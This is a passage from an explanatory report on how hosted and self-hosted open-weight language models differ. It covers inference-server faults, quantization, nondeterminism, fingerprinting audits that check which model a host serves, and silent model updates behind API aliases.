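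The new rules also do not give defenders the privacy that Hugging Face had with GLM-5.2. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. Organizations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control, but that option was not generally available in October.

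Verification also cannot protect a customer if the host has to withdraw the model. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly because of concerns that Chinese users could reach Mythos. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the decision (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The models returned at the end of the month with stronger safeguards against hacking.

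Governments could restrict open-weight models too. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (July 2026) reported that the American administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Copies that organizations had already downloaded would still run, but using them might become illegal. Hugging Face's fallback was a Chinese model, and the American government had already told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products.

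### Nvidia's purchase and dependence on one hub

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The price includes up to $1 billion in shares to retain Hugging Face's staff, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it, according to Channelchek's *Nvidia Just Made Its Second-Biggest Acquisition Ever*.

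Nvidia says that more than 18 million people use the hub to share over 3 million models, and that more than 200,000 companies use it. Google's and Microsoft's catalogs also include models from Hugging Face, so their customers may rely on the hub without visiting it. A long outage, a change in its rules or a successful attack on its files could therefore affect users of managed endpoints as well as self-hosters.

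Nvidia makes most of its money from the chips that run these models. It is also the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, and after the purchase it would own the site where its competitors publish their work. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) notes that rival chipmakers AMD, Intel and Qualcomm had invested in Hugging Face. They will receive part of the price and presumably lose any influence their stakes gave them. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as a way for Nvidia to tighten its hold on the software that AI developers use.

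Nvidia has promised that developers will not need its chips to use Hugging Face, and that the hub will keep accepting models from every developer and supporting other companies' chips and clouds. If it keeps these promises, most users may notice little change. Even then, Nvidia could favor its own products, for example by making new features work on its chips first. Regulators could make the promises conditions of the deal.

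A richer owner could also make the hub safer. Hugging Face's annual revenue had only recently reached about $100 million, according to The Stack, and separating millions of customers' files costs money. Nvidia says it will help improve the platform's reliability and safety.

The hub's owner also decides which models remain available. Hugging Face bans models designed for breaking into computer systems, and in early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its publisher had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found similar models still on the site in November, and Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only one. A company that needs a model for legitimate security tests could not easily predict from this whether the model would stay online.

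Government policy adds to the uncertainty. Nvidia has warned that restrictions on open-source AI or on models from China could harm the business. Several of the most widely used open-weight models, including DeepSeek's and Qwen, are Chinese, so such restrictions could remove much of what people use the hub for.

A private copy of the weights protects an organization if a model disappears, but the organization still needs somewhere to find new models and fixes. The largest alternatives to Hugging Face that Siddiq and colleagues examined, OpenCSG and ModelScope, are far smaller and documented no malware scanning of uploads.

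## Kimi K2 on different servers: why the same weights gave different results

A private copy preserves a model's weights, but the answers also depend on the software that runs the model. In late 2025 an engineer ran Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a self-hosted vLLM server. On one test, this setup produced about a sixth as many usable results as Moonshot's managed API. The engineer's account, vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, traces most of the gap to the chat template and the server software.

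The test measured tool calling. Each request lists tools the model can use, such as web search. To use one, the model writes a call, a short block of text with the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format. The server has to find the call in the model's text before the program that sent the request can run the tool.

Moonshot's test has 4,000 requests, not all of which need a tool. A call is valid if the server can read it and its inputs fit the tool's description. Moonshot's service answered 1,286 requests with a tool call, and all of those calls were valid. In the first run on vLLM, the model answered only 248 with a call, and 218 of those were valid.

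### The missing end of the prompt

Most of the failures happened because the server didn't pass a setting called `add_generation_prompt` to Kimi's chat template. Without it, the template left out the marker that opens the model's answer, so the prompt stopped right after the user's message. The model then continued the conversation as plain text instead of starting an answer or calling a tool.

The engineer found this by applying the template in a separate program instead of leaving it to vLLM, then sending the finished text to a vLLM address that accepts raw prompts. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in how vLLM applied the template.

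vLLM had dropped the setting because of a security precaution. It checks which settings a model's template function declares by name and passes only those. Kimi's function accepted `add_generation_prompt` through a catch-all for extra settings, so vLLM discarded it without an error message. Moonshot changed the model's files on Hugging Face to declare the setting by name. The engineer also proposed a change to vLLM so that it would pass the standard settings to any model that accepts them.

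### An empty message that became a list

The second fault affected conversations in which the model had already called a tool. A message that contains only a tool call has no ordinary text, so its content is empty. vLLM converts the content of every message into a list of parts, each with a type and some text, so it turned the empty content into a list with one empty part of type "text".

Kimi's template could only handle plain text. When it received the list, it copied the list's computer notation into the prompt:

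```
[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]
```

The model read this line of code in a place that should have been blank, which disrupted its answers. Moonshot changed the template to check whether the content is text or a list and handle each correctly.

### A parser that was too strict

Kimi gives each tool call an identifier in the form `functions.<tool name>:<number>`, such as `functions.search:2`. Sometimes the model wrote only `search:2`. vLLM's parser, the part that reads tool calls, looked for the tool's name after the dot. When the dot was missing, the parser failed and vLLM discarded the whole call, even if the rest of it was correct.

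The model tended to make this mistake when earlier calls in the conversation had identifiers in a different format, which it then imitated. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the page that describes the test, acknowledges that Moonshot's own API had generated the malformed identifiers in the test conversations. They cause no trouble on that API, which rewrites all earlier identifiers into the correct format before the model reads them. Moonshot recommends that other hosts and users do the same. Fixing the first two faults also made wrong identifiers much rarer.

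### After the fixes

| | Moonshot's service | vLLM, first run | vLLM, after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a tool call | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Invalid calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |

After the fixes, the engineer's post reports 971 valid calls and 316 invalid ones in its text, but 1,007 and 318 in its table. Moonshot's published results of 15 November 2025 match the table, so the text probably describes an earlier run.

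vLLM now made about as many calls as Moonshot's service, but nearly a quarter of them were invalid. In some, the model called a tool that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator that had appeared earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component it calls the Enforcer. While the model writes a tool call, the Enforcer lets it choose only tokens that fit one of the tools in the request. vLLM had no such component at the time, although the two teams were working on adding it. Moonshot's perfect score was therefore partly the work of its server, which people who download the weights do not get.

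Moonshot also measures whether a host calls tools on the same requests as its own official service does. The score combines the share of the host's calls that the official service also made with the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. After the fixes, vLLM scored 83.6%, close to the roughly 84% that the official service averages against itself. The official service doesn't match itself perfectly because the model chooses its tokens partly at random.

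The weights stayed the same throughout, and Moonshot made its corrections in the repository's other files. The engineer therefore lists the commits after which each version of K2 works properly, for users who have pinned an older commit. The fault was accidental, but like the altered templates that attackers published in 2026, it was visible only in the model's answers. The engineer found it because they could build the prompt themselves and read the model's raw output. Customers of a managed API usually see neither the finished prompt nor the text before parsing, so they would have to rely on the host to look for such a fault.

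### Results from other hosts

Moonshot ran the same test on companies that host K2. These are some of its results of 15 November 2025 for K2 0905, the version the engineer had used:

| Host or server | Tool calls | Share valid | Agreement with Moonshot's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | 100% | – |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 96.7% | At least 80% |
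| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% | At least 80% |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 73.1% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Moonshot AI treats 80% agreement as acceptable for this model. Three hosts not in the table, Volc, Baseten and AtlasCloud, had between 72% and 73% valid calls, like Together. These results are close to those for vLLM and SGLang, another open-source inference server, so the hosts may have been running similar software without a component like the Enforcer. Groq's calls were all valid but often came at different points from Moonshot's. Nebius made only half as many calls as Moonshot. The shortfall was smaller than in the first vLLM result, but it could have come from a similar fault in the prompt.

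A server that did well with one model did not always do well with the next. All of DeepInfra's calls were valid with K2 0905, but only 86.9% were valid with K2 Thinking, the reasoning version, which Moonshot tested on the same date. SGLang's share of valid calls rose from 73.1% with K2 0905 to 95.5% with K2 Thinking.

### The vendor verifier of April 2026

Moonshot released a broader set of tests, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with its K2.6 model in April 2026. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces the tests to the strange benchmark scores that users often reported after the release of K2 Thinking. Many of these users had used the wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot made its own API require a temperature of 1.0 and a "top-p" of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens, whenever the model reasons before it answers.

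One benchmark showed a large gap between Moonshot's service and another company's. Moonshot tested a range of hosts and found that such differences were "widespread". It worried that users could not tell a weakness in the model from a mistake in how a host ran it, and would blame the model.

The verifier has six parts:

| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the host enforces the required sampling settings; a host must pass before going on |
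| OCRBench | Reading text in images, as a five-minute check that image input works |
| MMMU Pro | Whether the host prepares many kinds of image correctly |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics with long answers, which exposes memory faults and quantization losses that short tests miss |
| K2VV ToolCall | Timing and format of tool calls |
| SWE-bench | Complete programming tasks; Moonshot has not published this part because it needs a sandbox |

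Running all the tests one after another took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. Customers of a managed API would not need the GPUs, but they would pay for all the tokens. Few customers would rerun the tests every time a host might have changed something, so Moonshot plans to maintain a public table of results. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models and works with the developers of vLLM and SGLang to fix faults in the software itself.

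Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) announced the earlier test's results and promoted Moonshot's own API as much better at tool calls. The April announcement gives scores only for Moonshot's service, such as 98.4% on AIME 2025, and none for the hosts that fell short. But anyone can run the published tests, and the vLLM engineer's experience supports Moonshot's complaint.

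### How far apart hosts are

Other models also show large differences between hosts. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI services, tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at eleven hosts. It ran AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, 32 times at each. The typical score was 93.3% at six hosts, 83.3% at Amazon, 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*). CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score.

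In May 2026 Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, compared 19 hosted versions of the same model, some of them from the same company:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| Tokens per second | 248 | 2,988 |
| Price per million tokens | $0.20 | $0.65 |

The gap on AIME is 9.5 points, although the paper's abstract gives 12.5. With 30 problems, 9.5 points is only about three more correct answers. The scores are far below those from Artificial Analysis, which had set the model to reason at length, so the two tests probably used different settings. If so, the settings affected the scores much more than the host did.

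*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used data from late 2025 to compare hosts on everything except the quality of their answers. Most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's price for popular models, but their speed and the length of text they accepted varied much more. Some hosts reported success when a request had failed, and returned an empty answer or hid the error message inside the response, so a program calling them could treat a failure as an answer. The share of slow responses ranged from under 0.3% at some hosts to nearly 5% at others. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, a service that directs requests to different hosts and benefits if customers think the differences matter.

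### Settings and server faults

Microsoft quickly traced Azure's low score to an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for how much the model should reason. Artificial Analysis had asked for "high", but every request ran at the default, "medium". Azure users could have seen weaker answers for some time without knowing that their setting had no effect. After Microsoft updated the servers, Azure's score rose to 93.3%. Groq's score also rose to that level after a fix, while Amazon's fell slightly to 80.0%, which Willison could not explain.

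Moonshot's fixed temperature prevents some mistakes of this kind, but it also stops users from choosing the temperature themselves. Jia (2026) wanted to test K2.6 at a temperature of zero for *HindsightBench*, and the service didn't allow that or let users turn off reasoning. On 256 of 258 questions in one test, the model used its entire 16,384-token limit on reasoning and never gave an answer.

Faults in the server software are harder to find than wrong settings. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, studied 70 such faults that developers of vLLM and SGLang had already resolved. In each case the server kept running and returned answers without an error message, but the answers were worse. The researchers sorted the causes into four groups:

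| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The server's general logic | 30.6% |
| Its version of a particular model, including settings and templates | 25.5% |
| Low-level routines that run on the GPU | 24.5% |
| Rounding errors with no mistake in the code | 19.4% |

One fault in vLLM lowered the score of Google's Gemma 3 on a common-sense test by nearly 30%. When asked for the total cost of a sandwich order, the model gave the correct answer, $29, in Hugging Face's Transformers library and $100 in vLLM. Developers spent months looking in the wrong place for the fault, which was in how vLLM handled a part of the model that processes only a limited stretch of text at a time.

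Ekka automates a comparison developers often make by hand, between a fast server and a slower one they trust. It sends the same prompt to vLLM and Transformers and records the intermediate results of both. AI agents work out which parts of the two programs correspond, and Ekka then looks for the first part where the results differ by more than rounding would explain. Its first diagnosis was correct for 80% of known faults, at about $30 each, and it also found four new faults that the developers confirmed. Only a host or a self-hoster can use Ekka, because it needs access to the server's internals.

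Self-hosters cannot always install the newest software. Moonshot AI's description page, *Kimi K2.6*, requires a version of Transformers from 4.57.1 up to but not including 5.0.0. Version 5.3.0 was the first to fix a flaw that let a model's settings file run an attacker's code. A self-hoster who follows Moonshot's instructions to get correct answers therefore installs a version with a known security flaw, and should at least check what the settings file refers to.

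Programs that score the answers can also distort a comparison. Jia found that a strict parser had rejected 100 of one model's answers because of misplaced commas. Accepting them changed the model's result by 5.8 points, with the same model and server.

### Quantization

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap on AIME to six versions of gpt-oss-120b that hosts sold as "Turbo" or 8-bit. These versions scored 9.0 points lower on average than the 13 labeled 16-bit. But OpenAI released this model with most of its weights already in a 4-bit format, so storing them in 8 bits need not lose any precision. The cheaper versions may have differed in other ways, such as how precisely the server did its calculations.

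Other evidence suggests that moderate quantization usually lowers test scores only slightly. Kadvani and colleagues collected published scores for models with 9 to 20 billion weights. On MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, 8-bit versions were never more than 0.77 points below the 16-bit originals, and most 4-bit versions lost between 0.43 and 1.43 points. The largest clear losses were about 4 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Differences on HumanEval, a programming test, meant little because, with only 164 problems, chance alone can move a score by several points.

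Test conditions could affect a benchmark score more than quantization did. Two groups scored the same 16-bit Qwen3-14B model on GSM8K and got 88.4% and 67.6%. A customer who compared a host's score with a published one might blame quantization for a difference caused by the test conditions.

Quantization lowers scores more for small models and on difficult reasoning. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports average scores over seven tests for a family of open models unrelated to Kimi K2. Every GGUF version of the larger models, including the 4-bit one, matched or beat the 16-bit original. The 4-bit versions of the two smallest models, with 3.7 and 0.9 billion weights, lost 6.9 and 5.3 points. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that 4-bit models usually kept their scores on general tests but lost more on hard mathematics, with an especially large drop for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025.

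Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* explains that ordinary quantization often hurts reasoning models because they write such long answers. Moonshot avoided much of this loss in K2 Thinking by applying 4-bit rounding to most of the weights in the last phase of training, so the model could adjust to it. The model runs about twice as fast in 4 bits, and all the scores Moonshot published for it come from the 4-bit version. A host that serves it in 4 bits is using the model as Moonshot intended.

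Moonshot released the later Kimi K3 in a 4-bit format too. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, a third-party conversion to another 4-bit format, scored within two standard errors of the published results on all four benchmarks its publisher ran, so chance could explain the differences.

A 16-bit version can even be the one whose results differ. Jia measured whether telling a model the date changed its economic forecasts. A change would suggest that the model remembered what happened after that date. With the same Qwen3.6-27B weights, the effect was 19.3 points in the 8-bit reference version, 17.2 in a 4-bit version and only 5.6 in the 16-bit version. This is one unusual test of one model, but it shows why a published result should include the number format.

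Final scores can also hide changes in how an agent works. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) found that a 4-bit Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion weights completed 80.0% of its tasks and the 16-bit version 81.3%, no clear difference. The 4-bit version needed only about 6.5 GB of memory. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) also found similar final scores, but the quantized agents had more failed tool calls, making the same kinds of mistakes as the originals more often. The benchmark allowed ten failures per task, so the agents could try again. An agent that books flights or sends email might not get a second try. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that coding agents could also keep their accuracy in 4 bits while using their tools differently and failing in different ways.

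### Batching and answers that vary at temperature zero

The same server can answer the same prompt differently even when nothing has changed. That is expected when it picks tokens partly at random. At a temperature of zero the answers should be identical, but they often aren't.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

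The variation starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

- (1,230 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding the second 4 gives 1,234 again, so the result is 1,230.
- 1,230 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8. Adding it to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

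The exact answer is 1,238. Real servers keep more digits than this in most steps, but they add so many numbers that small differences remain.

A busy server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The software divides each calculation according to the batch size to use the GPU fully. It might split a sum of 1,000 numbers into four groups of 250 in one batch and two groups of 500 in another. It rounds each group's total before combining them, so the results can differ slightly, but nothing from one user's prompt gets into another's answer.

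The difference usually has no effect, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer may then differ too.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that a server gives exactly the same answers when it receives exactly the same set of requests, so the main cause of the variation is not the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel processors finish their work, as many people had thought. Answers vary for a customer because the number of other people using the server changes unpredictably. A self-hoster who sends one request at a time can avoid much of this variation, but not necessarily all of it. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order of additions also depends on whether the server reuses stored work from earlier prompts.

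Xin and colleagues changed only how busy an SGLang server was, and its answers changed on 33 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, or 2.5%. The overall score may barely move, since some changes may fix wrong answers while others introduce errors. The changes could still affect anyone who needs the same answer to a particular question, such as a researcher checking an earlier result.

Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem by dividing the sums in the same way for every batch. A sum of 1,000 numbers, for example, always becomes three groups of 256 and one of 232. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The change also made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests instead of 26.

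vLLM and SGLang now offer similar modes, but they are slow on large models. In tests by Xin and colleagues on two models that each ran on four GPUs, the wait per token was 1.6 to 6.3 times as long with SGLang's mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long with vLLM's. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this cost may be why people mostly use such modes for debugging and checking. Detent, the system that Xin and colleagues built, keeps the fast routines but fixes in advance the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. After tuning for the expected traffic, it took only 4% to 17% longer per token than the normal servers.

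*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of GPUs could also change the answers, especially in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning. Self-hosters who want to repeat a result later therefore need to record the GPUs, the server version and the model's commit. With a managed API, the host controls all three.

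## Finding out which model a host is serving, and when it changes

Customers of a managed API choose a model by name and have to trust that the host runs that model. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem on a French government website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The site reaches many of its models through OpenRouter, the gateway that passes requests to different hosts. The site's operators cannot see what a company does to a request behind its API, and they warn that some hosts may serve quantized models without clearly saying so. The site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 and publishes a ranking, so a host serving a weakened copy could lower a good model's position.

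### Identifying a model from one-word answers

Customers can still learn a lot about a model from its answers. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identified models by their replies to requests such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Most models give the same few answers, but a model that gives an unusual one tends to repeat it. For example, one model might keep saying "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, when most say "lavender".

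Parikh put 96 of these questions to 94 models, in most cases eight times each, and counted how often each model gave each answer. These counts are the model's profile. To identify an unknown model, Parikh's program asks it the same questions and calculates a score for every profiled model:

```
score = sum over all answers of log( (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 × V) )
```

n is the number of times the profiled model gave that answer, and N is the number of answers in its profile for that question, normally eight. V is the number of different answers to the question across all the models, plus one. The fraction estimates how likely the profiled model is to give the answer. Without the added 0.1, a single answer missing from a model's profile would rule that model out. The model with the highest score is the best match.

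Suppose an unknown model answers "petrichor" to the question about a smell and "blue" to one about a color, and V is 10 for both questions. Two profiled models would score as follows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Said "petrichor" in its profile | 6 of 8 times | 0 of 8 times |
| Estimated probability | 6.1 ÷ 9 = 0.68 | 0.1 ÷ 9 = 0.011 |
| Said "blue" in its profile | 7 of 8 times | 8 of 8 times |
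| Estimated probability | 7.1 ÷ 9 = 0.79 | 8.1 ÷ 9 = 0.90 |
| Score (sum of natural logarithms) | −0.39 − 0.24 = −0.63 | −4.50 − 0.11 = −4.61 |

The unknown model is probably A, because A is about 53 times as likely as B to give this pair of answers. The common answer, "blue", hardly affects the result.

Picking one model out of 94 takes more than two answers. In Parikh's tests, the program identified the exact model 54.5% of the time from ten questions asked once each, 92.5% from forty and 98.4% from all 96. A random guess would be right 1.1% of the time. Parikh also tested ten models at a single host, DeepInfra, under code names, and the program identified all ten before Parikh looked at the key.

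### The OpenRouter audit of October 2026

On 2 October 2026 Parikh used this method to audit 14 open-weight models on OpenRouter, covering 104 combinations of model and host. Parikh asked each combination all 96 questions four times. Parikh could score 96 of the combinations, and 92 of those matched the model that the host claimed to serve. The audit took 36,918 requests and cost $7.20.

Parikh then ran further tests on the four that did not match:

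| Claimed model | Closest match | Rank of the claimed model among 94 | Explanation after further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91st | The host was serving Gemma 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2nd | Probably the claimed model with reasoning turned off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5th | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4th | Unresolved |

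The host's bills supported the finding that it was serving Google's Gemma 4 rather than Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Models split text into tokens differently, so the same message can have a different token count for each model. For three test messages, the host charged for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, the same as hosts listing Gemma 4, while other hosts listing Maverick charged for 15, 40 and 21. When Parikh asked the model for its name, it answered Gemma 4 in two of three attempts.

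The host told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release of Maverick, but it did not explain the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts on 15 October and had stopped listing this version by 20 October. Parikh did not establish whether the host had made a mistake or substituted the model on purpose. The host's price was between those of the two other Maverick hosts, so the price gave customers no reason to be suspicious.

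One wrong model among 96 is a low rate, but it could affect many of the people who requested that model. On the day of the audit, Parikh also sent OpenRouter ten requests for Maverick without choosing a host, and four of the responses had Gemma's token counts.

The other three cases are weaker evidence of a swap. Other hosts' copies of Kimi K2.5 also looked like Kimi K2 once Parikh turned their reasoning off. The Mistral version came from Mistral's own API, which may serve a newer release under the older name or add text that changes the answers. The DeepSeek version narrowly missed a match, and its closest match changed between runs.

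Two hosts can both match the model they claim to serve and still offer different services. Parikh found that 22 of the hosted versions gave answers noticeably different from those of the same model at other hosts, and 18 of those 22 had matched their claimed model. One cause was the reasoning setting. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on nearly every request at 11 of its 15 hosts, on no requests at three, and on 38% of requests at the remaining host.

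A dishonest host could also exploit gaps in the method. It can identify only models it has profiles for, so it would match an unfamiliar model to the nearest relative. The questions are public, so a host could recognize them and send them to the genuine model while sending everything else to a cheaper one.

Resellers of closed models may be less reliable than the hosts on OpenRouter. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 24 model versions at three such resellers, in which 45.8% failed an identity check. In one case, a request for GPT-5 went to GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model.

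### Tests that compare whole answers

An older approach is to compare a host's answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test that works like this:

1. The auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to a copy of the original weights, and collects several answers to each prompt from both.
2. A program takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token.
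3. It averages this count for pairs within the host's answers, for pairs within the copy's answers, and for mixed pairs with one answer from each. The distance is the sum of the two averages within a group, minus twice the average for mixed pairs.
4. It shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance, to see how large a distance chance alone would produce.

For example, if two answers from the same source share 12 tokens on average and two answers from different sources share 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the host runs the same model in the same way, the distance should be close to zero.

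The test typically caught a quantized or watermarked model 77% of the time, using about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. In the summer of 2024 the researchers applied it to 31 hosted versions of four Llama models, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights, and some of these were further from Meta's weights than a completely different model would have been.

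The test detects a difference in the answers but not its cause. The host may have quantized the weights or put a system prompt (a general instruction to the model) before the user's message. Even a harmless instruction can affect the result, because the test compares wording position by position and the instruction can change the wording from the first token on.

Wang and colleagues measured how often this would make an honest host look dishonest. They ran five small open-weight models with and without an added system prompt and left the weights unchanged. They then applied three tests, each of which should have concluded that the model was the same:

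| Added system prompt | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 wrongly flagged | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| A customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The rank-based test checks how highly a trusted copy ranks the tokens that the host's model chose. AgentProv, the researchers' own test, looks at tool calls rather than wording. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to add a calendar entry, and records which one the model picks. Models have stable preferences among such tools, and a short system prompt rarely changes them. A full test takes 1,000 requests and costs less than $1. AgentProv told apart all 630 possible pairs of 36 models.

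AgentProv does not catch every swap. In a simulation, a host sold GPT-4o but answered some requests with the cheaper GPT-4o mini. AgentProv no longer detected the swap when half of the requests went to GPT-4o. It also needs a trusted source of the claimed model, which for a closed model can only be the developer's own API.

Hosts often add text to a user's prompt. Wang and colleagues found that 44% of 75 hosted versions on OpenRouter billed for a different number of tokens than the model's official template would produce. Hosts normally bill for text they add, so an unusually high count can reveal it. Parikh found 19 versions that billed for more input than other hosts of the same model, though 15 of them still matched the claimed model. Developers also add text to prompts for their own models. A one-line question was billed as 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7 and 12 on GPT-4o. But some models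 could give the current date even though the text supplying it had not been billed, so a normal bill does not prove that a host has added nothing.

A hidden system prompt changes a model's answers, so a customer may care about it even if the weights are genuine. But because a hidden prompt can also make a comparison fail, an auditor needs more evidence than a failed comparison to accuse a host of substituting a model. In the Maverick case, Parikh had the fingerprint, the token counts and the model's own replies.

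### Names that stay while the model changes

A host can also change a model after a customer has checked it. Many API names are aliases, which the host can point to a newer model at any time. A dated snapshot name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to one fixed version.

DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists the models behind its alias deepseek-chat:

| Date of change | Model behind deepseek-chat |
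|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |
| By 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash, without reasoning |

According to DeepSeek, the March 2025 update raised the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 39.6 to 59.4. A researcher who ran that test in February and again in April would have got very different results from what looked like the same model. Another version, V3.1-Terminus, lasted only a week.

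DeepSeek announced each of these updates, but an application that called deepseek-chat would have kept running without an error after each one, so its owner would have had to read the log to know about them. In April 2026 DeepSeek gave three months' notice that it would retire the name.

A version number in the name does not guarantee a fixed model either. DeepSeek introduced deepseek-v4-flash in April 2026, replaced the model behind it with a further-trained one on 31 July, and on 10 September started sending requests for that name to V4.1 Flash.

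### The Silent Updates scorecard

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) examines how much companies disclose about such changes. Its scorecard covers nine developers that offer their own APIs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The 29 questions include whether a customer can request a version that will not change, whether the company announces changes in behavior, and how much notice it gives before it retires a model.

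The average score was 16.4 out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. Access to Meta's API was restricted for part of the study, which may have lowered its score. Small differences between companies mean little, because one researcher did all the scoring and the other checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score independently.

The answers to single questions are more informative than the totals:

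| What the company does | Developers |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a name that customers can pin to one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a list of which version each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version that it tested for safety | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider check that an API response came from the tested version | 0 of 9 |

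OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", but API customers choose from dated names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report does not explain which dated version produced which result. Anthropic came closest to solving this problem, because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company tested the final released version. Customers still have to take Anthropic's word that the API serves that version with the same system prompt and filters.

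Abraham and Bucknall scored only what outsiders can see, so a low score shows that customers would have trouble finding out about a secret model change, not that the company makes such changes.

They also scored seven hosts on four criteria, and six met three of them. Only Together AI stated the number format of its models. Replicate went furthest in identifying versions, labeling each one with a checksum of its contents and keeping old versions available, so a customer can request exactly the version they tested. Customers still have to trust that Replicate runs the version it names, but its practice shows that other hosts could offer fixed versions too.

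Some companies also restrict the tests that might reveal a change. Six of the nine developers had terms that forbade benchmarking or could be read as forbidding it. Cohere, which had one of the best scores for disclosure, banned benchmarking outright.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

A host can accidentally change a model's answers without knowing it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how three faults in the company's systems made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

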